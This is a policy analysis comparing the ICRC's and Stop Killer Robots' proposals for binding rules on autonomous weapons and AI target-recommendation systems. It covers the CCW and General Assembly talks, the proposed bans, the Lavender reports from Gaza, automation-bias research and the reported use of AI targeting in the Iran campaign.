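# The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots on binding rules for military AI

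## The two organisations, the law of war and the UN forums

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots both want governments to conclude a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Autonomous weapons pick out and strike targets without a person choosing each one. The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation with legal tasks given to it by states, while Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of campaigning groups.

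### A guardian of the law and a campaign

The ICRC began in 1863 and is based in Geneva. In wartime its staff visit prisoners, trace missing people and bring food and medicine to civilians. The organisation takes no side in a war, because its staff work on both sides of the front line and neither army would let them through if it thought they favoured the other.

States gave the ICRC its mandate in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, the treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, and in later protocols to them. The ICRC therefore considers itself neither an intergovernmental organisation, like the UN agencies, nor a non-governmental one. The ICRC (2017) explains that in a war between states, its delegates have a right to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and to check how their captors treat them. It may also offer its services unasked, and it reminds warring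 parties of their obligations.

Governments take the ICRC's legal opinions seriously mostly because the Geneva Conventions give it, in its own words, "a special role in ensuring the faithful application" of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which limits whom and what an army may attack and how. Its neutrality also makes it hard to dismiss as taking a side. But its interpretations of the law are not binding. States write the treaties, and the ICRC is an observer in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Russia objected to observers, including the ICRC, taking part and argued that they should speak only in informal sessions.

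The ICRC held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and has called for new binding rules since 2021. In 2023, its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly asked states to finish negotiating such rules by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026. The Associated Press noted in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) that the appeal does not call for a blanket ban.

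Stop Killer Robots is a pressure group with no legal mandate. According to its *The story so far*, representatives of seven non-governmental organisations (NGOs) met in New York in October 2012 and agreed to form a joint campaign, which they launched in London the following year. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. Several of the founders had helped to win treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and they set out to use the same method again. The coalition now has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, and a steering committee of twelve NGOs leads it. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, came from the ICRC, where she had worked for more than a decade.

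At its launch, the campaign wanted a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch said that such machines "should never be built", according to RTTNews' *Global Campaign To Stop "Killer Robots" Launched*. It now asks for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons systems. A pre-emptive ban suits a weapon that nobody has yet, but the broader category includes defensive guns that have been shooting down incoming missiles for years, and few governments seem likely to sign a treaty outlawing those. In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, van Rooijen also announced that the campaign's work had widened to include AI-enabled targeting and software that advises on the use of force. The treaty on autonomous weapons remains its main objective.

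### How an autonomous weapon works

In its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Both functions must be automatic, so a missile that only steers itself, or locks on to a target its operator has already picked, does not count. The definition does not require AI. A landmine meets it because one person lays the mine and another person's footstep sets it off.

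A more modern case is the loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area. Some models can attack autonomously. Suppose an army sends one to destroy air-defence radars. An officer sets the search area and a time limit, then launches it, and after that nobody has to approve anything. Its sensors pick up radar signals, though those in other weapons might measure heat, shape, speed, weight or sound. Software compares the signals with a target profile, the generalised pattern of sensor data that triggers a strike. Here the profile would be the signals typical of one type of enemy radar. If the signals match, the munition dives and explodes. Otherwise it keeps circling until its time runs out.

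The officer knows the type of target the profile describes, the area and the length of the mission, but has not picked out a particular radar. According to the ICRC, users of these weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. So they cannot know who will be standing next to it. Something the officer never meant to hit may also resemble the profile closely enough to trigger a strike.

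The pilot of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, sees a particular lorry on a screen and chooses to fire at it now, however far away the pilot is. The same hardware can work both ways. The KUB-BLA, a loitering munition that Russia reportedly used in Ukraine, can take its target from an operator watching a video link or, by some reports, from an onboard guidance system. Stop Killer Robots would call it an autonomous weapon only if, in the second mode, it attacked when something matched a target profile, without human approval. An inspector examining the munition might not be able to tell which mode its owner intends to use.

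Decision-support systems analyse data and advise people, for example by recommending targets, but a person formally decides whether to attack. The ICRC excludes these systems from its definition of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots also treats the two as separate categories, although it campaigns on both.

Whether armies already use autonomous weapons depends on how broadly the term is defined. The ICRC considers them already in use, because it counts mines, close-in guns that defend against missiles, active protection systems and certain loitering munitions. Apart from mines, most of these fire at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always under the supervision of an operator who can intervene. Stop Killer Robots' undated *Frequently asked questions* describes autonomous weapons more narrowly, as weapons that use sensor processing to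 choose a target and determine where and when to attack, without human approval. The campaign knew of no verified report of such use when it wrote them. A UN panel had earlier reported that loitering munitions in Libya "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to an operator, which is evidence of what the weapons could do but does not establish that any of them chose and struck a target on its own.

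### Four rules of IHL

IHL places duties on people, not weapons. The ICRC therefore asks whether a person using an autonomous weapon can still do what the law requires, and four rules matter most to that question.

The first rule is distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature. Others become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. If an army borrows a civilian van to take soldiers to the front, the enemy may attack the van during that journey. The van is a civilian object again once its owner gets it back and drives it to work.

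Proportionality governs attacks on lawful targets that will also hurt civilians. The attacker must not go ahead if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Blowing up one parked army lorry brings little military advantage, and could kill dozens of people if the lorry is beside a crowded market. This problem doesn't arise if the lorry is on an empty road.

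Precautions in attack are the steps the law requires before and during a strike. Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. If a pilot on the way to bomb a barracks learns that the soldiers have left and families have moved in, the pilot must turn back.

Nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through wounds, sickness, surrender or capture. A soldier lying unconscious after an explosion is a clear case. Surrender can be harder to recognise, and governments disagree about its signs. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as an offer to talk.

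All of these rules require a judgement about particular people and things at a particular time. The last human decision an autonomous weapon requires is the decision to activate it, possibly hours before it strikes. The ICRC therefore treats every strike as a separate attack that begins at activation. On this reading, the user must be satisfied before activating the weapon that any strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any moment of its mission, would be lawful.

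States disagree on what counts as one attack. Several, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold that military advantage should be assessed for an attack "as a whole", so a strike that looks excessive alone may be considered acceptable as part of a larger operation. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes serve a common aim, for instance when several munitions hit the radars of a single air-defence system, but not where they merely come from the same weapon.

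### Where states negotiate, and how they decide

Since 2014 most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. It has 128 parties, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The convention is a framework, and its prohibitions are in five protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UNODA says any party may propose another protocol. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and 111 of the 128 parties have joined the one on blinding lasers. Advocates of new rules like that example because states adopted the protocol in 1995, before anyone had used the weapon.

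The CCW's parties decide by consensus, which means that no state formally objects. This requires less than unanimity, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026), who work at the UN's disarmament office, explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A government may dislike parts of a text, say so for the record and still let it pass, but a single government that objects can block it. Ebo and Prizeman write that the rule has helped to keep militarily important states in the CCW but has also made substantive progress difficult. They also observe, about another disarmament body, that governments can hide behind the one delegation that breaks consensus, so that opposition looks more isolated than it is.

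Inside the CCW, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. The parties set it up in 2016 after three years of informal meetings. It first met in November 2017, after an earlier session was cancelled for lack of money. In 2018 and 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which confirm among other things that IHL applies to these weapons. More recently it has worked on a "rolling text" of draft elements for a future instrument, and its chair revises the text as the talks go on.

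The group also needs consensus for its recommendations, and it cannot open treaty negotiations itself. It reports to the parties, who must also agree by consensus on a mandate to negotiate, so a state that opposes the project can block it at either stage. The parties review the convention every five years. In 2021, by the campaign's account, a handful of states including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to develop rules. The ICRC (2026) asked states to use the next review, in November 2026, to launch negotiations on a new protocol. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

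The UN General Assembly decides by majority. Nearly every state is a member, each has one vote, and none has a veto. Drafts on weapons go first to its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and often votes. In the 2025 session, 49 of the 63 drafts the committee adopted went to a vote, by Ebo and Prizeman's count. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 states in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining. Two years later, a third resolution drew 164 votes in favour. But the Assembly's resolutions are generally only recommendations, and in the 2025 text the majority could only call on the CCW's parties to complete their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations".

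A majority can, however, adopt the text of a treaty and leave states to decide whether to join. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional arms, at a consensus conference in March 2013. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. But a vote cannot make objecting states sign a treaty. Voting also produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-weapon states stayed away from those negotiations.

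Stop Killer Robots is more willing to accept that drawback than the states that prefer the CCW. It wants talks in a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none", though it has continued to lobby in the CCW. In May 2025 the Assembly held two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Ninety-six states took part, but the consultations had no mandate to negotiate.

A separate General Assembly discussion deals with military AI in general. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* includes autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis in that field. The ICRC addresses decision-support systems in this discussion, through its 2025 submission to the Secretary-General on military AI, and leaves them out of its proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

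## What the proposed rules on autonomous weapons would ban and limit

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and limit how armies use the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty with similar rules, partly for different reasons.

### Two bans and four kinds of limit

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It bases this on international humanitarian law, which already forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC's December 2025 legal paper compares using an unpredictable autonomous weapon to firing blind.

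A weapon may fail this test because of its design. Software that keeps learning after launch may start to strike in circumstances its user never foresaw, and drones in a swarm react to one another in ways a commander can predict only as probabilities. A weapon can also fail because of where it is used. A munition that recognises troop carriers may be predictable in an empty desert but unpredictable on a road where civilian lorries could trigger it. The ICRC therefore expects users to know how the sensors and target profile will perform at night, in bad weather, or against enemy deception.

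How much understanding is "sufficient" remains open, because the ICRC asks for a reasonable degree of certainty but sets no error rate. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One (2021) to expect a debate about what counts as an unpredictable weapon. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, which might include any drone with a trained image recogniser, even if its software never changes after it leaves the factory. But the ICRC's detailed reasoning mostly concerns software that does change, and a treaty based on that reasoning would ban far fewer weapons.

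The other ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons. The legal problem is that a person's protection depends on things that sensors cannot measure. In the ICRC's example, a civilian stealing weapons from a military base is still legally protected from attack if he means to sell them for personal gain, but loses that protection during the theft if he is doing it to help the other side. Sensors may also produce similar data for a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it to fire. The ICRC adds that an army sending out large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

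The ICRC also has an ethical reason. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), it found that concerns about human agency, dignity and moral responsibility are most acute when a weapon targets humans directly.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes four kinds of limit:

- Limits on targets, such as allowing only military objectives by nature. A warship is still a warship an hour after activation, whereas a hotel with troops in it may have emptied.
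- Limits on duration, area and scale. The shorter the mission, the smaller the area and the fewer the strikes, the less can change after the user has judged the attack lawful.
- Limits on situations, such as keeping the weapons away from civilians and civilian objects. A user who cannot know where a strike will happen cannot weigh the civilian harm it will do.
- Requirements for human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Without a working control, attackers can't meet their duty to call off an unlawful attack.

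The ICRC's position has become stricter since 2021. That year it suggested that states might, for example, limit targets to military objectives by nature and allow the weapons only where no civilians are present. By December 2025 it was writing that new rules "must" contain both limits. It added that a weapon nobody can supervise needs a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

The limit on targets reduces the risk that an object's legal status will change, but it does less to prevent mistaken identity. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US military academy, gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. They are military by nature, but knowing this doesn't help establish whether an object detected by a sensor is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". The ICRC responds that military equipment usually looks less like civilian property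 than other targets do. A sonar profile of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, while a profile of the utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive may well match the trucks of fleeing families.

### Six cases

The ICRC's proposed rules would allow a warship to use a close-in gun that fires at incoming missiles, often too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. The missiles are military by nature, the sea around the ship is usually empty of civilians, and the crew can switch the gun off. The rules would probably not allow the gun to run in autonomous mode in a busy harbour.

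The proposed rules would also allow a loitering munition that searches for and attacks air-defence radars, if its user kept the search area small and the mission short. If one of the radars stood beside a block of flats, existing law might still permit an attack on it, provided the expected civilian harm was not excessive. But the ICRC's limit on the situations in which autonomous weapons may be used would rule out the loitering munition, so the army would have to use a weapon whose operator chooses the target and when to strike.

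The proposed rules would ban a sentry gun that fires at anything with the heat and outline of a person, even if the ground in front of it is empty. The ban would not apply if a soldier has to approve each shot, because the gun would then not be an autonomous weapon system.

Crewed tanks are a harder case. A munition whose target profile describes a type of tank will kill the people inside, but the ban on targeting people does not cover it because a vehicle triggers the strike. The landmine treaty similarly bans mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines. This distinction makes the rule easy to apply, but the ICRC's argument about surrender also applies to people inside vehicles. A tank whose crew has just hung out a white flag may still match the profile. In the notes to its position, the ICRC (2021) quotes an earlier study it wrote with the research institute SIPRI, which found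 that the ethical concerns could also arise with inhabited targets such as military vehicles. The ICRC nonetheless allows attacks on these targets, within the four limits.

A drone pilot might pick out a lorry on a screen and then let the software steer the last stretch, perhaps because jamming is about to cut the radio link. The drone is not an autonomous weapon in this case, because the pilot chose the target. It becomes one if its software can look for another lorry after losing the first in smoke. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, drew a similar distinction on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, between a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the system makes its own selection. He added that what matters is what a system can do, not what it was designed for. A drone with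 an autonomous mode might therefore count as an autonomous weapon even if its maker meant that mode as a backup.

The same distinction matters for reports from Ukraine. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026), Stop Killer Robots wrote that armies were now deploying autonomous weapons to the battlefield, "for example in Ukraine", but it described no particular strike. A Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026 refers more cautiously to AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. A drone that only follows a target chosen by its pilot would fit the Reuters wording but fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The two accounts are good evidence that weapons in Ukraine are becoming more automated, but they do not show how often, if ever, a weapon there has selected its own target.

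The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) provides the last case, in which an army briefly moves its personnel in a civilian bus. An autonomous weapon activated then might strike after the bus has returned to civilian service, so the ICRC would not let such weapons attack buses at all.

### What the GGE kept and dropped

The ICRC submitted the working paper in August 2026, shortly before the GGE's final session. It asked states to keep the draft's definition, its ban on using weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack, its detailed measures for human judgement and control, and its requirements for realistic testing. It also wanted to keep a paragraph requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

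The ICRC considered the draft good enough to start treaty negotiations, but found two provisions missing. Its proposed paragraph 35 bis would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Its proposed paragraph 36(b) bis would restrict the use of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, as earlier versions of the draft had done. The ICRC feared that without these additions the text would "merely restate" existing IHL.

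It also supported the ban on targeting people because of risks beyond the battlefield. Once such weapons exist, the police may acquire them, and human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals may get them too.

The GGE adopted its report by consensus at the end of the session, without the anti-personnel ban. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that the ICRC's delegate named that ban as an outstanding issue at a preparatory meeting a few days later. The report very probably also omits the restriction to military objectives by nature. The delegate did not mention this restriction, but said that the report recalls general rules of IHL without turning them into specific guidance. None of the states that listed the report's achievements included such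 a restriction.

The ICRC also lost the predictability paragraph, which it had hoped to keep. The paragraph was still in the draft on 3 September but was gone by the next night. The chair had already reworded it, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), because some delegations did not accept its vocabulary as agreed terms of IHL. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. References to ethics and to design and development were also removed, and the scope was narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL.

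The report contains a working definition and affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Norway's delegate pointed out that, among other omissions, it doesn't require a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity but still wanted negotiations to begin based on it.

### What Stop Killer Robots wants

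Stop Killer Robots' test of an acceptable weapon is meaningful human control, which requires a person to have enough understanding, judgement and ability to intervene to really decide on a use of force. In practice this overlaps with the ICRC's test of predictability. In its comments on the GGE draft, the campaign called an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects "a key component of meaningful human control". In *Box V* (2026), it told governments that responsibility can be meaningful only if somebody had meaningful control of the weapon.

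The ICRC also writes about human control and judgement, but it mostly derives them from what international humanitarian law requires of people who carry out attacks. Stop Killer Robots thinks that is too narrow. In August 2026 it complained that the talks had become so focused on legal compliance that they risked playing down the wider importance of human control.

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign's main reason is what it calls digital dehumanisation, in which a sensor turns a person into data, such as a heat signature or a pattern of movement, and a machine acts on the data. The campaign considers this wrong in itself, even if the machine picks out the right person every time, because nobody recognises the victim as a human being before the machine kills them. The ICRC makes a similar ethical argument about dignity, but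 its legal argument depends on machines making mistakes. A weapon that recognised surrender as reliably as a good soldier does would weaken much of the legal argument but not the objection to digital dehumanisation.

That objection also applies outside war. Police and border guards could use sensors to select whom to hurt, and the campaign wants rules for them too. The ICRC shares the concern about police, but it wants a protocol to the CCW, a convention on armed conflict. A ban on developing autonomous anti-personnel weapons would help indirectly, since there would be none for the police to buy. But it would not regulate autonomous tear gas or rubber bullets as fully as a treaty whose scope included human rights law.

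The two also differ in their emphasis on limits for objects. The ICRC insists on restricting these targets to military objectives by nature. The campaign's August briefing asks for the anti-personnel ban by name but does not mention that restriction. Still, campaigners do not think that protecting people from being targeted is enough. Article 36, a British member of the coalition, proposed the ban in *Targeting people* (2019) and stressed there that it would not deal with all the other concerns about autonomous weapons.

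### Is existing law enough?

Russia says existing law is sufficient. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that international humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing case for additional bans or restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States has also opposed a new binding instrument because it considers existing law sufficient, according to Reuters.

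The objection that new rules would repeat existing law has some force, because the ICRC itself derives most of its proposals from that law. It writes that states should already arrive at many of the same limits if they rigorously review new weapons before adopting them, as the law requires many states to do.

The ICRC's main answer is that governments interpret the law differently, and a common text would make clear to commanders and manufacturers what they may do. In September, for example, Türkiye accepted the GGE report on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, that references to human control set no standard beyond existing IHL, and that Türkiye was not bound by Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks and that it has never joined. A government can therefore agree that "existing law applies" and still mean fewer duties than another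 government does.

That answer alone justifies clearer rules, but not stricter ones. The ban on targeting people and the restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature would forbid some attacks that are lawful today, and the ICRC accepts that parts of its proposal go beyond existing IHL. Those parts have to be justified separately, by arguing that the risk is too high. Russia's reply doesn't address that argument, because general rules can apply to a weapon and still leave so much to the judgement of the person who activates it that too many mistakes occur.

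### Could machines do better than soldiers?

Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some shoot first because they think they are about to die. Nobody dies if a machine waits too long and the enemy destroys it. Russia's delegate argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce harm, though he gave no figures.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* replies briefly that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. This is not a strong reply, because civilian deaths in those wars depend heavily on what commanders chose to attack and how much explosive they used. The deaths are therefore weak evidence of whether a machine would identify a given target better than a person.

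The legal paper has better answers. A weapon that performs well in tests may do worse in combat, where the enemy feeds it false signals and hacks it. Accuracy also means hitting whatever matches the target profile, which may include a person who is trying to surrender. Using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an army from precautions it could have taken with another weapon. If a drone with a human operator is available and would let someone call off the strike, the law may require the army to use it instead.

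Comparing autonomous weapons with an unaided soldier is also slightly unfair, because an army can give a human operator the same sensors and precision guidance and leave the decision to the operator. Machines have their clearest advantage when a human has no time to decide, as with incoming missiles, and the ICRC's proposed rules would permit autonomous defence in those cases.

### Would the ban forbid lawful attacks?

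A ban on using autonomous weapons against people would rule out some lawful attacks. For example, a company of soldiers might be crossing open ground at night, with no civilians for miles and no sign that anyone wants to surrender. Attacking them would be lawful, and an autonomous weapon might do it without harming anyone the law protects. The ICRC comes close to conceding this. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations, but it does not say that there are none.

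It replies that weapons treaties have also covered weapons with lawful uses. States have banned anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers and certain exploding bullets after weighing their military value against the harm they do, and have kept versions of the same technology for use against objects. A ban would also still allow attacks on the soldiers on the open ground by other means, including a drone whose pilot chooses them.

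Armies would therefore lose a method of attack, and the loss would matter most where jamming is heavy and the link fails before the pilot has time to choose a target. Armies that expect to fight in such conditions have a reason to want weapons that need no link. The ICRC argues for acting before they depend on these weapons. A ban now would take away little that armies already have, since they mainly use autonomous weapons against objects. That may change, as Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, expects better AI and sensors to bring autonomous targeting to a wider range of targets and places. The ICRC notes that landmines were banned after armies had adopted them, and military powers have been reluctant to give them up before their potential enemies do.

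## AI that recommends targets to a human decision-maker

Decision-support software searches an army's intelligence for people and places the army may want to attack, and an officer then decides whether to attack them. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both think this software can endanger civilians. The ICRC wants armies to use it carefully, while Stop Killer Robots wants them to stop basing attacks on it until there are rules.

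### From data to strike

A system that recommends targets begins with data. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* mentions satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals.

Suppose an army is looking for ammunition depots. The software compares new satellite images with pictures of known depots and finds a warehouse with similar loading bays. Several phones that were once at an enemy barracks have also been at the warehouse, so the software moves the building up a ranked list. An analyst checks whether the building holds ammunition. A commander considers who lives next door, whether the expected harm to them would be excessive, and which munition and time of day would reduce it. If the commander approves, a crew carries out the strike.

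Other software may help with later steps, such as estimating civilian deaths. The ICRC warns that an error in one system can spread through the whole process. If the first program mistakes a bakery for a depot, a second may underestimate civilian deaths by counting the building as empty at night, when the bakers are at work.

Systems that recommend people as targets can work in a similar way. A model learns patterns from data about known fighters and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Somebody has to decide what score puts a person on the list, and a lower threshold produces more names but usually more mistakes. A high score is evidence only that a person's data resembles that of known fighters. For example, a taxi driver who often carries fighters may have a phone record much like theirs.

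A system that recommends targets to a human decision-maker is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses each target and can refuse to attack it. But the definition of an autonomous weapon sets no standard for how that person decides. An officer who approves a hundred names in an hour without opening the files has still intervened, so the system falls outside the definition.

Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, also from 2025, argues that strikes with only "nominal human approval" are close to autonomous ones. It adds that an army could connect the list of recommended targets directly to a weapon that attacks whatever is on it. The software would then be part of an autonomous weapon.

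### Lavender's 37,000 names

The best-known example is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, described it in April 2024 after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10% were wrong. Officers nevertheless spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

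The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in three working days. Twenty seconds is too little time to examine the evidence that a man is a fighter, so if the officers' account is right, the human review could have caught few of the errors.

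These figures don't establish how many of the 3,700 died, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. The error rate is also uncertain. A random sample of 400 names, for example, would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the number of people wrongly listed could be anywhere from 2,600 to 4,800. No comparable figure exists for how often analysts working without Lavender misidentified people.

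Some of the worst harm the officers described came from a policy set by people. The army considered 15 to 20 civilian deaths acceptable for each junior Hamas operative, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, and even an error-free target list would not have prevented those deaths. In the officers' account, people approved the strikes, which makes Lavender a decision-support system, though CIVICUS Lens counts it as an autonomous weapon.

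### Why a reviewer may agree with the machine

More time would not solve the whole problem because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

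Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports a larger experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, in some cases with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too readily. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Training might therefore help, though a short course that teaches only a little could make people rely on AI too readily.

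Neither experiment tested officers choosing targets in a war, so the percentages can't be applied to Gaza or any other war. The experiments are still good evidence that having a person review a machine's recommendation does not guarantee an independent check.

Automation bias also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful attack. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute (2026), an international law institute in The Hague, points out that intent and knowledge are difficult to prove. An officer who kills a family because the screen showed a command post may have made an honest mistake of fact, which can be a defence to a war crimes charge. Her colleague Taylor Kate Woodcock found that sustained reliance on AI subtly changes how commanders make legal assessments.

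### What is known about Iran

US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help identify targets in the air campaign against Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that Maven was reportedly integrated with Anthropic's language model Claude, and that US forces relied on the two to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that xAI's Grok has since become part of Maven. But early in the war, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how US forces were using Maven.

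Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said, according to Chatham House, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at the same time and some of the targets were probably on file before the war.

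On the first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors in the campaign. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the Pentagon was looking into whether outdated intelligence or AI had played any role.

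Minab is therefore weak evidence against AI targeting so far, because an analyst with an old map could have made the same mistake without AI. But software that draws on an old database can present its contents as a fresh recommendation, and a reviewer in a hurry may not check the date.

The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. Human Rights Watch argues that, whatever the investigation finds, an army that chose a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for checking less. Planners of an air campaign can often choose a slower method, unlike a crew shooting at an incoming missile.

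### The ICRC asks for constraints on use

The ICRC's recommendations on AI that supports human decisions have become more specific over six years. In its 2019 paper on AI and machine learning in armed conflict, the ICRC called for a human-centred approach, in which AI serves the people who make decisions and does not replace them. In November 2022 it held two expert workshops with the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for humanitarian law and human rights. The ICRC cites the resulting 2024 report for its finding that automation bias is especially strong in stressful situations. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI in resolution 79/239. The ICRC's submission in April 2025 contained sixteen preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems.

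The ICRC takes existing international humanitarian law as its starting point for these systems and wants armies to limit how they build and use the software. It leaves room for further legal instruments "where necessary" but proposes no new treaty here, whereas it wants two new legally binding bans on autonomous weapons. This fits its reading of the existing rules, since a commander with a list of recommended targets can still judge each one before the strike, which the user of an autonomous weapon cannot do.

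Apart from automation bias, many of the ICRC's worries concern data. Good data are scarce in a war, and the enemy deliberately supplies false data. If a model has learned that ammunition travels in a certain type of lorry, its advice becomes dangerous once the enemy switches to vans and farmers start driving the lorries. Systems may also reproduce biases about age, gender, ethnicity or disability. With machine learning, the user may be unable to find out why the system recommended a particular person as a target. The ICRC also fears that faster decisions will increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

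The ICRC says developers should design review screens that don't overwhelm users and that let them challenge a result. Users must not make a recommendation the sole basis of a legal assessment. They must compare it with all other information reasonably available, which would rule out approving a strike after checking only that the target is a man. The ICRC also wants armies to keep up "tactical patience", if necessary by slowing down parts of the process.

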